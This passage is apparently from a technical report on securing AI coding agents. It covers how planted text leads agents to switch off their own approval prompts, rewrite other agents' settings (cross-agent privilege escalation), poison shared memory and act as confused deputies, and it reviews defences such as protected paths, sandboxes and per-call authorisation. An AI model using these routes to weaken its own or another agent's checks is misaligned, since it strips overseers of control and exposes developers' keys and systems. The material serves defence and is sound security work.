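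A locked build script probably still runs tests that the agent writes. If the key is available while those tests run, the agent can reach it through a test as easily as it could by editing an unlocked script. It's safer to split the build into two jobs. One runs the tests and has no key. The other holds the key and runs only a short release script that the agent can't change. The developer can still ask the agent to repair the build, but a person has to make any change to the release script. The split protects the key, but somebody still has to check the software published with it.

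In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model by default blocks commits whose code would send secrets out of the repository when it runs. It also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. These checks help, but they depend on the model detecting the danger in a script.

### Agents that changed their own settings

CVE-2025-53773 is a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot's agent mode in the editor VS Code. The agent could write files in the workspace without approval, including a settings file where an experimental option could turn off all confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how text planted in a source file, a web page or an issue could lead the agent to turn this option on. Copilot applied the change immediately, and the agent could then run any command as the developer. Johann Rehberger, who runs Embrace The Red, reported the flaw on 29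 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August patches.

Rehberger had described the same pattern in the coding agent Amp a few days earlier, and he reported it in Amazon's Kiro that August. He warned that developers often run several agents in one project, where one agent can overwrite another's configuration.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor saved each edit to disk before offering developers buttons to keep or undo it. Since VS Code reloads its settings whenever they change, a harmful setting could take effect before the developer had read it. GitHub's tester demonstrated this by editing the developer's personal settings file, which is outside the project, to change the command that started a tool server. The new command ran before the tester could respond.

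GitHub stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace and made it ask for confirmation before editing sensitive files. GitHub (2025) announced the confirmation step in September, with version 1.104 of VS Code. Two months later, Microsoft disclosed two ways to bypass it.

On 11 November 2025, Microsoft's advisory *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (GHSA-fvj9-444r-2v75) described a high-severity flaw in Copilot Chat. The guard did not treat creating a sensitive file the same way as editing an existing one, so an agent acting on planted text could get past the check and end up running an attacker's code. Version 0.32.5 applied the same guard to both.

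A second Microsoft advisory with the same date and title, GHSA-pv7g-9595-vx6g, covered a flaw of moderate severity with the same consequence. Copilot Chat had not validated the file paths that the agent passed to the editing tools, and the fix was to validate them. Microsoft classified the flaw as path traversal, in which a path leads outside the directory meant to contain it. Such flaws are hard to eliminate permanently. In June 2026, stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) listed another path traversal flaw in Copilot and VS Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature.

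A broader survey suggests that these weren't isolated slips. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents, whose names they withheld while the makers worked on fixes. They found 15 security issues and managed to run arbitrary commands in five of the agents without any approval from the user. Two of the issues concerned configuration:

- One agent kept its approval setting in a workspace file that it could edit, so it could switch off the approvals. This was probably the Copilot flaw itself, since the setting has the same name.
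- Another agent could overwrite its tool-server configuration, and the harness would run whatever command the file contained when it next started the server.

Other people had already reported both to the makers. Lee and colleagues also found that all but one of the agents mishandled symbolic links, so a link inside the project could lead to a file outside it. Some makers regarded certain issues as intended behaviour and declined to fix them, arguing that the user starts the attack by asking the agent to read something. That's a weak excuse, because people use these agents to read unfamiliar projects.

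In the Claude Code cases, harmful settings could come with a stranger's repository, without the agent writing anything. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that hooks, tool-server entries and environment variables in the project could run shell commands and expose the developer's Anthropic API key, the secret used to identify and bill an account. Check Point, the security company where Donenfeld and Vanunu work, says that Claude Code could act on these settings before the user consented. In Biba's terms, the harness gave a level-1 download the authority of a level-3 file as soon as it arrived.

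According to BeyondMachines, Anthropic fixed the hook problem in version 1.0.87 in September 2025. It fixed CVE-2025-59536, which also allowed commands to run, in version 1.0.111 that October. It fixed CVE-2026-21852, which exposed the key, in version 2.0.65 in January 2026. Blocking the agent from writing to its settings would not, alone, have prevented any of these three problems.

### Trained refusals and approval prompts

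A model maker can train a model not to touch its own permissions. This helps and requires almost nothing of the developer. But GitHub's tester found in 2025 that planted text could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was apparently the best trained against such attacks, yet it could still reliably be tricked. Newer models do much better, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, but a good record on known attacks doesn't make a model a reference monitor. Training also causes a problem when developers do want the agent to change a setting, because the model has to work out whether the request really came from them.

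An approval prompt lets the developer decide whether an agent can change its settings, provided that the prompt appears before the harness saves the file. In VS Code, a developer can list patterns for sensitive files, and supported editing tools then ask before saving changes to them. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* says the prompt may not appear if the session allows all actions or if the developer has already saved an approval for that exact file. It also says the patterns don't catch every change that the agent makes through terminal commands or other tools.

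New Copilot sessions start by default with manual permissions, which use the developer's approval settings. However, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that sessions in a separate worktree, a second working copy of the repository, always run tool calls without confirmation. The worktree keeps the files apart, but the agent still has access to the rest of the machine, so this option is less cautious than a developer might reasonably assume.

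A developer who wants help with configuration has to answer a prompt for each edit, which is easy for a single change but tedious for a long clean-up. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that people who approve many requests give less attention to each one, so prompts work best when the list of sensitive files is short.

### Protected paths

Claude Code has a built-in list of protected paths. It asks before writing to them in manual mode and in the mode that accepts ordinary edits automatically. In auto mode, the second model usually decides whether to allow the write. The mode that bypasses permissions removes the protection.

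Claude Code runs this check before it consults the developer's saved rules for allowing edits, so those rules don't override it. Otherwise, a project could include a rule allowing edits to its own settings folder, and the list would protect nothing. Claude Code also resolves symbolic links before checking a path against the list, which deals with the problem Lee and colleagues found in most agents.

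The list omits some files in the inventory, including ordinary build scripts and an instruction file at the root of a project, which Claude Code loads as standing guidance. Adding them would bring more prompts, since developers constantly ask agents to edit such files. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in an older version of its *Configure permissions* documentation, which exempted the folders for skills, subagents and custom commands because Claude routinely wrote there. The current list no longer names those folders as exceptions, but it does exempt the agent's saved notes.

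A developer who wants Claude to work on its own configuration can approve each write, or allow edits to the project's settings folder for the rest of the session. The second option is convenient, but it covers the whole folder, so an agent that only needed to correct a skill can also edit the hooks. A stricter option is the setting that blocks writes outside the working directories. It also stops Claude Code's editing tools from changing settings files in any mode, so the developer has to edit those files by hand.

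### Read-only mounts and sandboxes

A path list works only if the harness recognises every way of writing to a file. The operating system can enforce the limit instead, by mounting a folder read-only. The agent's programs can then read the folder, but the operating system rejects any attempt to change it, whether from an editor, a script or a program that a script started, so the harness doesn't have to work out what a command will do.

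Making a settings file read-only blocks writes that approval rules can miss, because the restriction applies however the command is written. Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands a convenience and "not a security boundary", partly because its detection of file writes is limited and an obfuscated command can get past it.

The default limits, however, leave most of the project writable. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write to the working directory, and GitHub's gives Copilot read and write access to the workspace. This suits source code, but the workspace also contains many control files. Both sandboxes let the developer deny access to particular paths, and Copilot's also lets the developer make additional folders read-only.

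It also matters which tools run inside the sandbox. As Anthropic described it in May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox covered only shell commands and the programs they started, while the built-in editing tools relied on the permission system. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, confines the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not the rest of the editor, including the language servers that analyse code. If one of those unconfined components later reads a file the agent wrote, the agent may gain influence outside its sandbox, as it does through the build system.

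Harnesses also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the command unsandboxed, though a setting could make the command fail instead. According to Kilo's *Sandboxing*, the coding agent Kilo refuses to run the affected tool. But Kilo's sandbox is off by default, so only users who turn it on get this stricter behaviour.

The sandbox's configuration belongs in the inventory too. Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from the organisation's, the user's and the project's settings, so the project's settings file can add folders to those the sandbox already allows. An agent that can write to that file may be able to give its later commands write access to more folders.

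A read-only mount is the most inconvenient of the defences so far for a developer who wants help with settings, because the agent can't change them even with the developer's approval. It can instead write a proposed version in another folder for the developer to copy into place. Some tools also don't work in a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker, which runs programs in containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and suggests running it outside. Every such exception needs scrutiny, since a program outside the sandbox may be able to change the files the sandbox protects.

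### Settings that an administrator holds

Moving the settings out of the project makes it harder for a repository to supply its own permissions. The command-line version of Copilot, for example, keeps its list of trusted folders in the user's home directory, according to GitHub. Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit in two agents that stored memories outside the workspace, where an attacker inside it couldn't reach them. But a different location isn't enough if the agent can write there too, which is how GitHub's tester changed a settings file outside the workspace.

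An organisation can go further and enforce settings that the developer's own files cannot override. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* explains that an administrator's value overrides the default, the user's setting and the project's setting, so an agent cannot change that option by adding a line to the project file. Anthropic's managed settings can disable auto mode or the mode that bypasses permissions.

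The managed copy still needs protection on the machine that uses it. Claude Code stores a copy of the organisation's settings under the user's home directory, and its protected paths include that copy and its signature. An agent that can run commands as administrator might be able to change the policy itself, so it shouldn't have administrator rights.

A policy also works only in harnesses that implement it. Claude and Codex can run inside VS Code, but they can't enforce the controls an organisation sets for Copilot. VS Code therefore disables both harnesses when those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. Without this rule, a developer or an agent could escape a restriction by switching to another harness.

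Fixing settings centrally causes delays. If the company has fixed an option, neither the developer nor an agent acting for them can change it, so someone has to ask the administrator even for a harmless change. That delay seems reasonable for a ban on skipping permission checks, which should rarely change, but not for the list of test commands in a project that changes every week.

### Credentials that depend on the configuration

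The defences so far try to stop a bad change. A company can instead allow the change but withhold credentials until someone has approved the new configuration. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes changes whenever the input does. When a person approves a configuration *C*, the system that issues credentials records *h* = *H*(*C*). Later it releases the deployment key only if

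*H*(*C*′) = *h*,

where *C*′ is the configuration in use at that moment. If anything has changed, the values differ and the key stays locked until a person approves the new version.

Most current tools attach trust to something broader, such as a whole project or skill. In VS Code, once a developer has trusted a project, its tool-server configuration can start without a separate trust prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises checking that configuration beforehand, including other people's changes to it. Li and colleagues describe a similar gap in skills, where a single approval gives lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025, researchers used this gap to run live ransomware through a skill.

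*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that systems should authorise each action when it happens rather than rely on broad trust granted at the start. Checking the hash each time a credential is used applies that principle to configuration. It also catches changes made by any route, including the agent's editor, a shell command, a symbolic link or a colleague's update. A freshly cloned project has no approved hash, so its settings would get no credentials until someone had looked at them.

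The details decide whether the scheme works:

- The issuing system has to keep the approved hash where the agent can't write, or the agent could approve its own change.
- It has to compute the hash from the same bytes that the harness or build system will load. Otherwise the agent could change a file between the check and its use.
- The hash has to cover which files exist as well as what they contain, so that a newly created settings file counts as a change. Copilot's first guard missed exactly this case.
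- It has to cover the closed list of control files. If the release script loads another file that the hash leaves out, an attacker can change that file instead.

In the running example, the company could bind the deployment key to the release script and its settings. The developer could then let the agent rewrite both without approving each edit, and the tests would still run. The release job would not get the key until someone with authority over releases had reviewed and approved the changes together. This is probably the most convenient of the strong defences for a developer who wants the agent to edit configuration, because one review can cover many edits.

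Locking the key whenever the hash changes becomes a nuisance if the hash covers files that change often. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would lock the key just as an attack would, and after repeated interruptions the reviewer may stop reading the changes. The company should therefore keep the release script short and leave ordinary source code out of the hash.

Withholding a credential also doesn't restrict a program that already has authority and reads a file the agent can edit. If an agent edits a shell profile, its changes run with the developer's full rights the next time a terminal opens, and no credential-issuing system can block them. Files like that still need to be locked against writes by the agent.

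## Agents that can change one another's settings

Suppose the developer in the running example installs Codex alongside Claude Code and uses both in the same repository. Each harness guards its own settings but treats the other's settings folder as an ordinary part of the project, so each agent may be able to loosen the other's restrictions even if it can't loosen its own.

In September 2025, Johann Rehberger, who reported the Copilot flaw, described this attack and named it cross-agent privilege escalation. Text planted in something one agent reads leads it to relax another agent's settings. The second agent then runs with fewer checks and can relax the first agent's settings in turn, which Rehberger called "a loop of escalating privilege and control". Willison (2025) noted in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that well-designed agents could by then no longer edit their own settings, but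 that running several together brought the vulnerability back. Willison's remedy was to run agents in a locked-down container. That protects the rest of the machine, but two agents in the same container can still reach each other's files.

Makers have since closed part of the gap. The protected paths of Claude Code and Codex overlap only in places:

| Folder in the project | Claude Code | Codex |
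|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's settings | Protected | Open to automatic edits |
| VS Code's settings, which Copilot uses | Protected | Open to automatic edits |
| Codex's settings | Not on the protected list | Read-only |

The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May 2026. By default, Codex asks before editing anything outside the workspace, so another agent's settings are safer in the developer's home directory than in the project. Codex makes its own settings folder read-only, but only if the folder already exists. If it doesn't, an agent may be able to create it, which was the weakness in Copilot's first guard.

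A harness can also limit the damage by treating its own project settings as untrusted. Claude Code does this only in part. Anthropic still lets a project file turn on automatic file edits, so Codex could write a file that turns them on. Microsoft warns developers not to assume that a setting for one harness protects another.

### The default roles in Amazon's AgentCore

Agents that share a cloud account can have the same problem without sharing any folder. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, each agent acts under a role that lists which operations it may perform and on which resources. An agent can also have a memory store, which holds past conversations and facts for later sessions. If a developer doesn't name a role, Amazon's starter toolkit creates one, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*.

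Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these automatic roles had a wildcard where they should have named the agent's own memory store. The wildcard matched every memory store in the account, so any agent with the default role could read or alter the memory of all the others.

An agent still needed a memory's identifier to access it, but the role let the agent download any of the account's container images, the packages of files from which the service runs agents. Unit 42 found the identifier inside one. The role also let an agent start any other agent and use any code interpreter. An interpreter runs code under its own role, so an agent could use permissions that it lacked itself.

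Unit 42 reported this to Amazon on 17 November 2025, and Amazon sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. Amazon agreed that the automatic roles do not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs, and said they "should never be used in a production system". It also updated its documentation to state that the roles are for development and testing.

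A note in the documentation protects only the people who read it, and a team that puts a prototype into service with the default role keeps the wildcard unless someone remembers to replace it. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) describes a June test that reproduced the problem with two test agents in one account. One agent wrote a false record into the other's memory, and AgentCore's own process for condensing conversations turned it into a memory that carried over to later sessions. The run took about four minutes, most of it spent setting up the agents. Torkura's company sells this simulation, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the result follows directly from permissions that Amazon doesn't dispute.

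Torkura also found that Amazon's logs leave out reads and writes of agent memory unless the customer turns on extra logging. Even then, the log records that a write happened but not what the agent wrote. A company that discovers the wildcard late may be unable to tell which memories it can still trust.

AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects, though in mid-2026 it said that tool's policies were also unsuitable for production. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* no longer includes any rights over memory. It still lets an agent download every container image in its region of the account. In its toolkit guide, AWS advises narrowing that permission to the agent's own images.

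### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud's platform for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot's conversation flow. Within a Google Cloud project, all agents that used Code Blocks ran them in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers couldn't inspect.

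One file in that environment prepared and ran every Code Block, and any Code Block could overwrite it. Someone with permission to edit a single agent could replace the file and control what ran for every agent in the project that used Code Blocks. The replacement could read live conversations and send messages in a chatbot's name, for example to ask a customer for a password. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the agent's settings would look normal while the altered file kept running. Google's logs didn't record the change.

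Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a partial fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw, and Google says it knows of no customer compromise, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

Varonis calls the flaw critical, but exploiting it required existing access, which according to The Hacker News (2026) realistically meant a malicious employee or a stolen developer account. The attack did not require misleading a model. The case is relevant here because a permission that appeared to allow editing one chatbot in effect allowed running code for all of them. An agent that maintained a chatbot for a developer would have had the same power.

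### Levels for the whole workspace or account

In Biba's terms, the two coding agents are subjects at level 2, and each one's settings are an object at level 3, so the writing rule forbids either agent from changing the other's settings. But no one applies a single set of levels to both agents. Claude Code in effect ranks its own settings at level 3 and Codex's at level 1, along with the rest of the project, and Codex does the reverse. Each harness enforces its own ranking correctly, but each agent can still change the other's settings.

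Biba's ranking by potential damage still works for a shared file if it counts the damage to whichever agent depends on the file most. If *i*ₕ(*o*) is the level that harness *h* would give to object *o*, the level for the whole workspace should be

*i*(*o*) = max over *h* of *i*ₕ(*o*).

Codex's settings then stay at level 3 whichever agent tries to change them.

The Dialogflow case has the same structure. If two chatbots' Code Blocks are both at level 2, the file that runs them belongs at level 3, because it controls both chatbots. Either Code Block could write to that file and so raise itself above the other.

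Agent memory is harder to rank. An AgentCore agent that talks to the public reads strangers' messages, so the low-water mark rule drops it to level 1. If memories are at level 2, two such agents with the default role can each write to the other's memories, which rank above both agents. A ban on writing to a higher level would stop this, but it would also stop each agent from saving its own memories. Raising both agents to level 2 would let them save memories again, but it would also let each write to the other's, because Biba allows writing at one's own level.

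Biba's compartments can stop agents at the same level from changing one another's memories. A subject may write to an object only if the subject's level is high enough and its compartments include all of the object's. If agent *a* and its memory have the label (2, {*a*}), and agent *b* and its memory have the label (2, {*b*}), then *a* can save its own memories but can't write to *b*'s. In AgentCore, this means replacing the asterisk with the name of one memory store. Even with compartments, a stranger can still mislead *a* into saving something false in its own store.

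### Merging the write graphs

To find these links, a developer or administrator can extend the closed list of control files from one agent to all of them. Let *W*(*a*) be everything that agent *a* can write to, and *C*(*b*) the closed list of control files for agent *b*. Draw an arrow

*a* → *b* whenever *W*(*a*) and *C*(*b*) have at least one member in common.

The arrows for a single agent form its write graph. Locking an agent's own settings removes the arrow from *a* to itself, but *a* → *b* → *a* gives it another way back, and only a merged graph contains that route. The procedure has four steps:

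1. List every agent that can write to the workspace or account, and the user account or role it acts under. Include agents inside code editors, agents that run on a schedule and build jobs that call a model.
2. Work out *W* and *C* for each agent and merge the arrows into one graph. Expand every wildcard into the resources it matches, since the AgentCore problem came down to one character.
3. Remove the arrows that nobody needs by giving agents separate workspaces, user accounts and roles.
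4. Repeat the check whenever someone adds an agent or changes a role.

The graph can include only the links its author knows about. An AgentCore customer could have found the wildcard by reading the role, but a Dialogflow customer couldn't have known that all the chatbots depended on one writable file, because Google ran the environment that contained it. If a provider doesn't document how it isolates agents, it's safer to assume that agents in the same project can reach each other, and to put sensitive ones in a project of their own.

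### A case with three agents

Suppose the developer's company uses three agents from different makers. A coding agent writes changes, a review agent comments on them, and a release agent publishes the software with the deployment key. All three work in one folder under the developer's user account, and their settings are in the repository. Each agent's harness locks that agent's settings but leaves the other files writable, including the other agents' settings.

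Each of the three agents can change the settings of the other two, which makes six direct paths between agents. There are also six indirect paths, because an agent can reach each of the others through the third. The path from the coding agent to the release agent matters most, since it lets an agent without the deployment key influence one that has it. Each agent can also affect its own settings by four routes, two through one other agent and two through both.

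The company now gives each agent its own copy of the repository and its own user account. Without separate accounts, the agents might still be able to access each other's folders. The company also limits what each agent can send to the shared repository. The coding agent can propose changes, the review agent can only comment, and the release agent can only publish.

Two links remain because the repository contains settings. If the coding agent edits the release agent's settings in its own copy, the edit reaches the release agent once the company merges the change. The review agent may receive altered settings before the merge if it opens the proposed version of the project to inspect it. The company removes both links by moving the review and release agents' control files out of the repository to a place that only an administrator can change.

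| Arrangement | Direct links | Paths between agents | Routes back to an agent's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One folder and one user account | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Separate copies, accounts and repository rights | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with control files outside the repository | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover only writes to control files. The coding agent's source code still reaches the release agent, so someone has to review it before publication, and messages between agents need a separate check. Separation also means that three copies of a project get out of sync, and that a developer who wants to adjust the review agent has to go through an administrator.

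The drawbacks look more reasonable once the company adds a fourth agent. With the same access to the shared folder, it would raise the direct links from 6 to 12 and the paths from 12 to 60. A new agent can also change how existing files are used. A folder of notes may be harmless until someone installs a harness that loads it as instructions, and by then the other agents may have been writing to it for months.

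## Checking every tool call: the confused deputy problem

Locked settings and separate accounts limit what an agent can do, but someone else may still be able to choose how it uses its remaining rights. For example, someone could get a release agent to publish the wrong version of a program with the permissions it already has. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority leads it to misuse its own.

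### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), an engineer's "nearly true story" about the loss of a billing file at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler kept in a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

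The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the whole directory, and let the compiler overwrite the records. The customer never had permission to change that file.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all of SYSX either, since some people had legitimate access to it. A check for the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend it whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

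The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

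Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. Customers can pass on only the capabilities they already have, so a customer without one for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it. A file name doesn't give this protection, because anyone can type it and the right to write to the file is granted separately.

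### An agent as a deputy

A coding agent is in the compiler's position for a whole session. It has standing authority, meaning that the harness supplies tools and credentials at the start, they usually stay valid, and the model decides call by call how to use them. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent goes wrong differently from Hardy's compiler: a probabilistic model makes the decision, the authority comes from several parties, and the misleading request arrives inside a document or an email. Tymshare's customer had to type the file name where the compiler expected one, whereas an agent may pick up a name from anything it reads.

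*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a short definition. Let *Priv*(*x*) be the set of pairs (*o*, *r*) for which *x* has right *r* to object *o*. A confused deputy exists when

(*o*, *r*) ∉ *Priv*(*U*) and (*o*, *r*) ∈ *Priv*(*D*),

and the deputy *D* uses that right as a consequence of a request from the user *U*. Neither set changes, so an audit that compares permissions before and after the incident would find nothing.

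Biba's ban on writing up doesn't prevent this. If the customer is at level 1 and the compiler and the billing file are at level 3, the compiler is writing to a file at its own level, which the rule allows. Biba's invocation rule would block the attack by forbidding the customer to call a higher-level compiler, but it would also stop customers from compiling anything.

Between agents, the invocation rule is more practical. Suppose a review agent reads a stranger's proposed change and falls to level 1. It may then no longer ask a release agent at level 3 to publish, so the stranger can't reach the release agent through it. The harness's refusal matters because the release agent might well comply with the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

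If the release agent reads the stranger's text itself, there is no call between agents to block, so protection depends on the rule for how reading affects an agent's integrity level. Under the low-water mark rule, reading the text lowers the agent's level, and Narisetty and colleagues write that the agent could then no longer authorise a high-integrity action.

### A user without the right, and a stranger who picks the value

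Siu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent for every employee's salary. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative work there. If the agent answers, it uses its own access to give the user data they have no right to see. This can happen without any injected text, and the user may mean no harm. A system can prevent it by checking the user's rights as well as the agent's.

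That check wouldn't help in another of their examples. A user asks a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe website tells the assistant which of the user's saved payment methods to use. Both the user and the assistant are allowed to use that payment method, and the purchase serves the user's request. The problem is that a stranger chose an argument that only the user should have chosen. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of misuse as a case where the agent's authority is real but "the use is not intended".

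Siu and colleagues treat the payment as a security violation, but their combined formula would allow it, because paying for the ingredients serves the user's task. To catch the payment, a system has to check who chose each important value, as well as whether the action is useful.

Likewise, checking the developer's rights wouldn't stop instructions in a README from controlling where the coding agent gets its packages, because the developer is allowed to install software from anywhere.

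### Where capabilities stop helping

Rajani, Garg and Rezk tested Hardy's remedy mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They modelled programs in which an attacker's code and a privileged deputy's code share memory. They defined a protected location as safe if the attacker either can't affect its final value or could have written that value directly.

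They proved that capabilities stop attacks like the one on the billing file, where the attacker has to hand the deputy a reference. But an attacker can still succeed if the deputy already holds the reference:

- The attacker supplies a value, and the deputy copies it into the protected location. A web server that passes a customer's malicious input to a database is an example.
- The attacker controls a condition, and the deputy writes one of two values depending on it.

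Capabilities alone prevent every attack only if the privileged code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't change directly. Rajani and colleagues call such restrictions "extremely strong", and these restrictions would make most deputies useless.

An agent that chooses among its own capabilities is exposed in this way. Suppose it holds one capability for publishing to a private test registry and another for the public registry, and a sentence in the README leads the model to pick the public one. The README's author didn't have to forge or supply a capability, because the agent already held a genuine one. Hardy's compiler would have used fixed code to select the right capability for each file, but a model selects one based on text that strangers may have written.

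A strict capability system can still leave a channel for a confused deputy, as the proof by Rajani and colleagues shows, so Surapani and colleagues overstate when they write that it leaves none. Capabilities protect an agent mainly through what the harness withholds. An agent without a capability for the public registry can't publish there, whatever it reads. Each capability also has to be narrow, because one that covers a whole email service still lets the model choose the recipient.

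*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) is designed to narrow the choice by issuing a capability for each call. The model proposes a call and states its purpose. A program outside the model checks the proposal against a policy and, if it passes, issues a signed token for that action and resource. A separate gateway verifies the token before the call runs. In the paper's banking example, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

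The stated purpose is weak evidence, since the model supplies it and a misled model can state an acceptable one. AgentCap therefore also checks where protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, came from, and rejects a value that only untrusted content supports. Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap |
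|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

In some of the remaining attacks, the attacker only wanted the model to write a certain reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a source it had failed to label as untrusted. Without an attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao left the study of attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

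### Frameworks that check the tool but not the values

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the code that carries them out. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether the argument values in a particular call were authorised. This missing check, which Mellafe Zuvic calls per-call authorisation, has to happen before the call runs.

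LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the model's arguments. They may first check the arguments' format, for example that an account number is text, but a stranger's account number would also pass this check. LangChain's callbacks can observe a call but can't reliably block it. Developers can add a human approval step in either framework, but neither requires one.

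Stripe's toolkit can limit an agent to certain operations, and the key it uses can have limited rights. Within those limits, the public code forwards the amount, the customer and other values the model chose. Stripe's servers may make further checks, but the audit didn't cover them.

The audit doesn't show that any particular product is vulnerable, since a developer may have added the missing check. But the default matters because models sometimes propose unauthorised calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. On average, twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3 per cent of trials and fifteen flagship models in 18.9 per cent. One flagship never attempted it, while some others often did. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, so these rates show how often a framework would need to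 refuse a call, not how often real attacks succeed.

### ScopeGate and the changed payout account

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a short program between the model and the tools. It contains no language model. Suppose a shop's agent can change the account that receives the shop's income, and planted text leads it to propose a stranger's account. ScopeGate has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The policy has to list the tool. It lists the one for changing the payout account, so the call passes.
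2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted argument has to have an approved value. The policy approves only the shop's own account, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** For a payment or refund, the amount has to be a real number between zero and a fixed limit.
4. **Idempotency.** A call that changes something may need a unique key from a trusted source, so that repeating the request doesn't repeat the payment.
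5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage that applies, and treats its own errors as refusals.

Such a program can easily go wrong. An early version of the money check refused amounts above the limit, but it let through "not a number", a special computer value that is neither above nor below any number. The corrected version accepts only amounts inside the permitted range, which excludes "not a number".

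The list of approved accounts must never come from model output. If the model could add an account, the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list, and the check would compare one false value with another. Mellafe Zuvic extends the ban to lists that a model drafts before the session starts and lists that the system downloads from a source the model can influence. In Biba's terms, the list is a control file at level 3, and a model that has read a stranger's text is at too low a level to write it, either directly or by supplying a draft.

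This ban excludes some working designs, including CapScope, which relies on permissions that a model predicts. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with another defence, Progent, using policies that the model wrote for Progent at run time. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent let through about as few attacks as AgentCap, but completed only 68.0 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, compared with AgentCap's 78.4 per cent. So a model-written policy can work, at least against attacks that don't target the policy itself, but the simple argument for why ScopeGate should resist attacks doesn't apply to it.

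In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, including altered spellings, invisible characters, values of the wrong type and missing keys. Mellafe Zuvic then let a model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the model why each refused call was refused. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts. It also allowed all 10 harmless calls. The samples are small and Mellafe Zuvic is ScopeGate's own author, but the refusal of the stranger's account follows directly from the rule.

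The rule's simplicity also limits what it can do. If the shop changes banks, the agent can't enter the new account until a person has approved it, and by then the person has done most of the work. ScopeGate also checks each argument separately, so if two suppliers are on the approved list, a payment meant for one can go to the other. Shell commands are even harder to check, because nobody can list every acceptable command for a coding agent.

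ScopeGate also has to intercept every call. If the coding agent can read the payment key and open a shell, it can contact the payment service without using the guarded tool. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check at the service that holds the money is hard to bypass, but the service may be able to identify only whose credential it received. They recommend checks at several points.

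### Labels and flows in SEAgent

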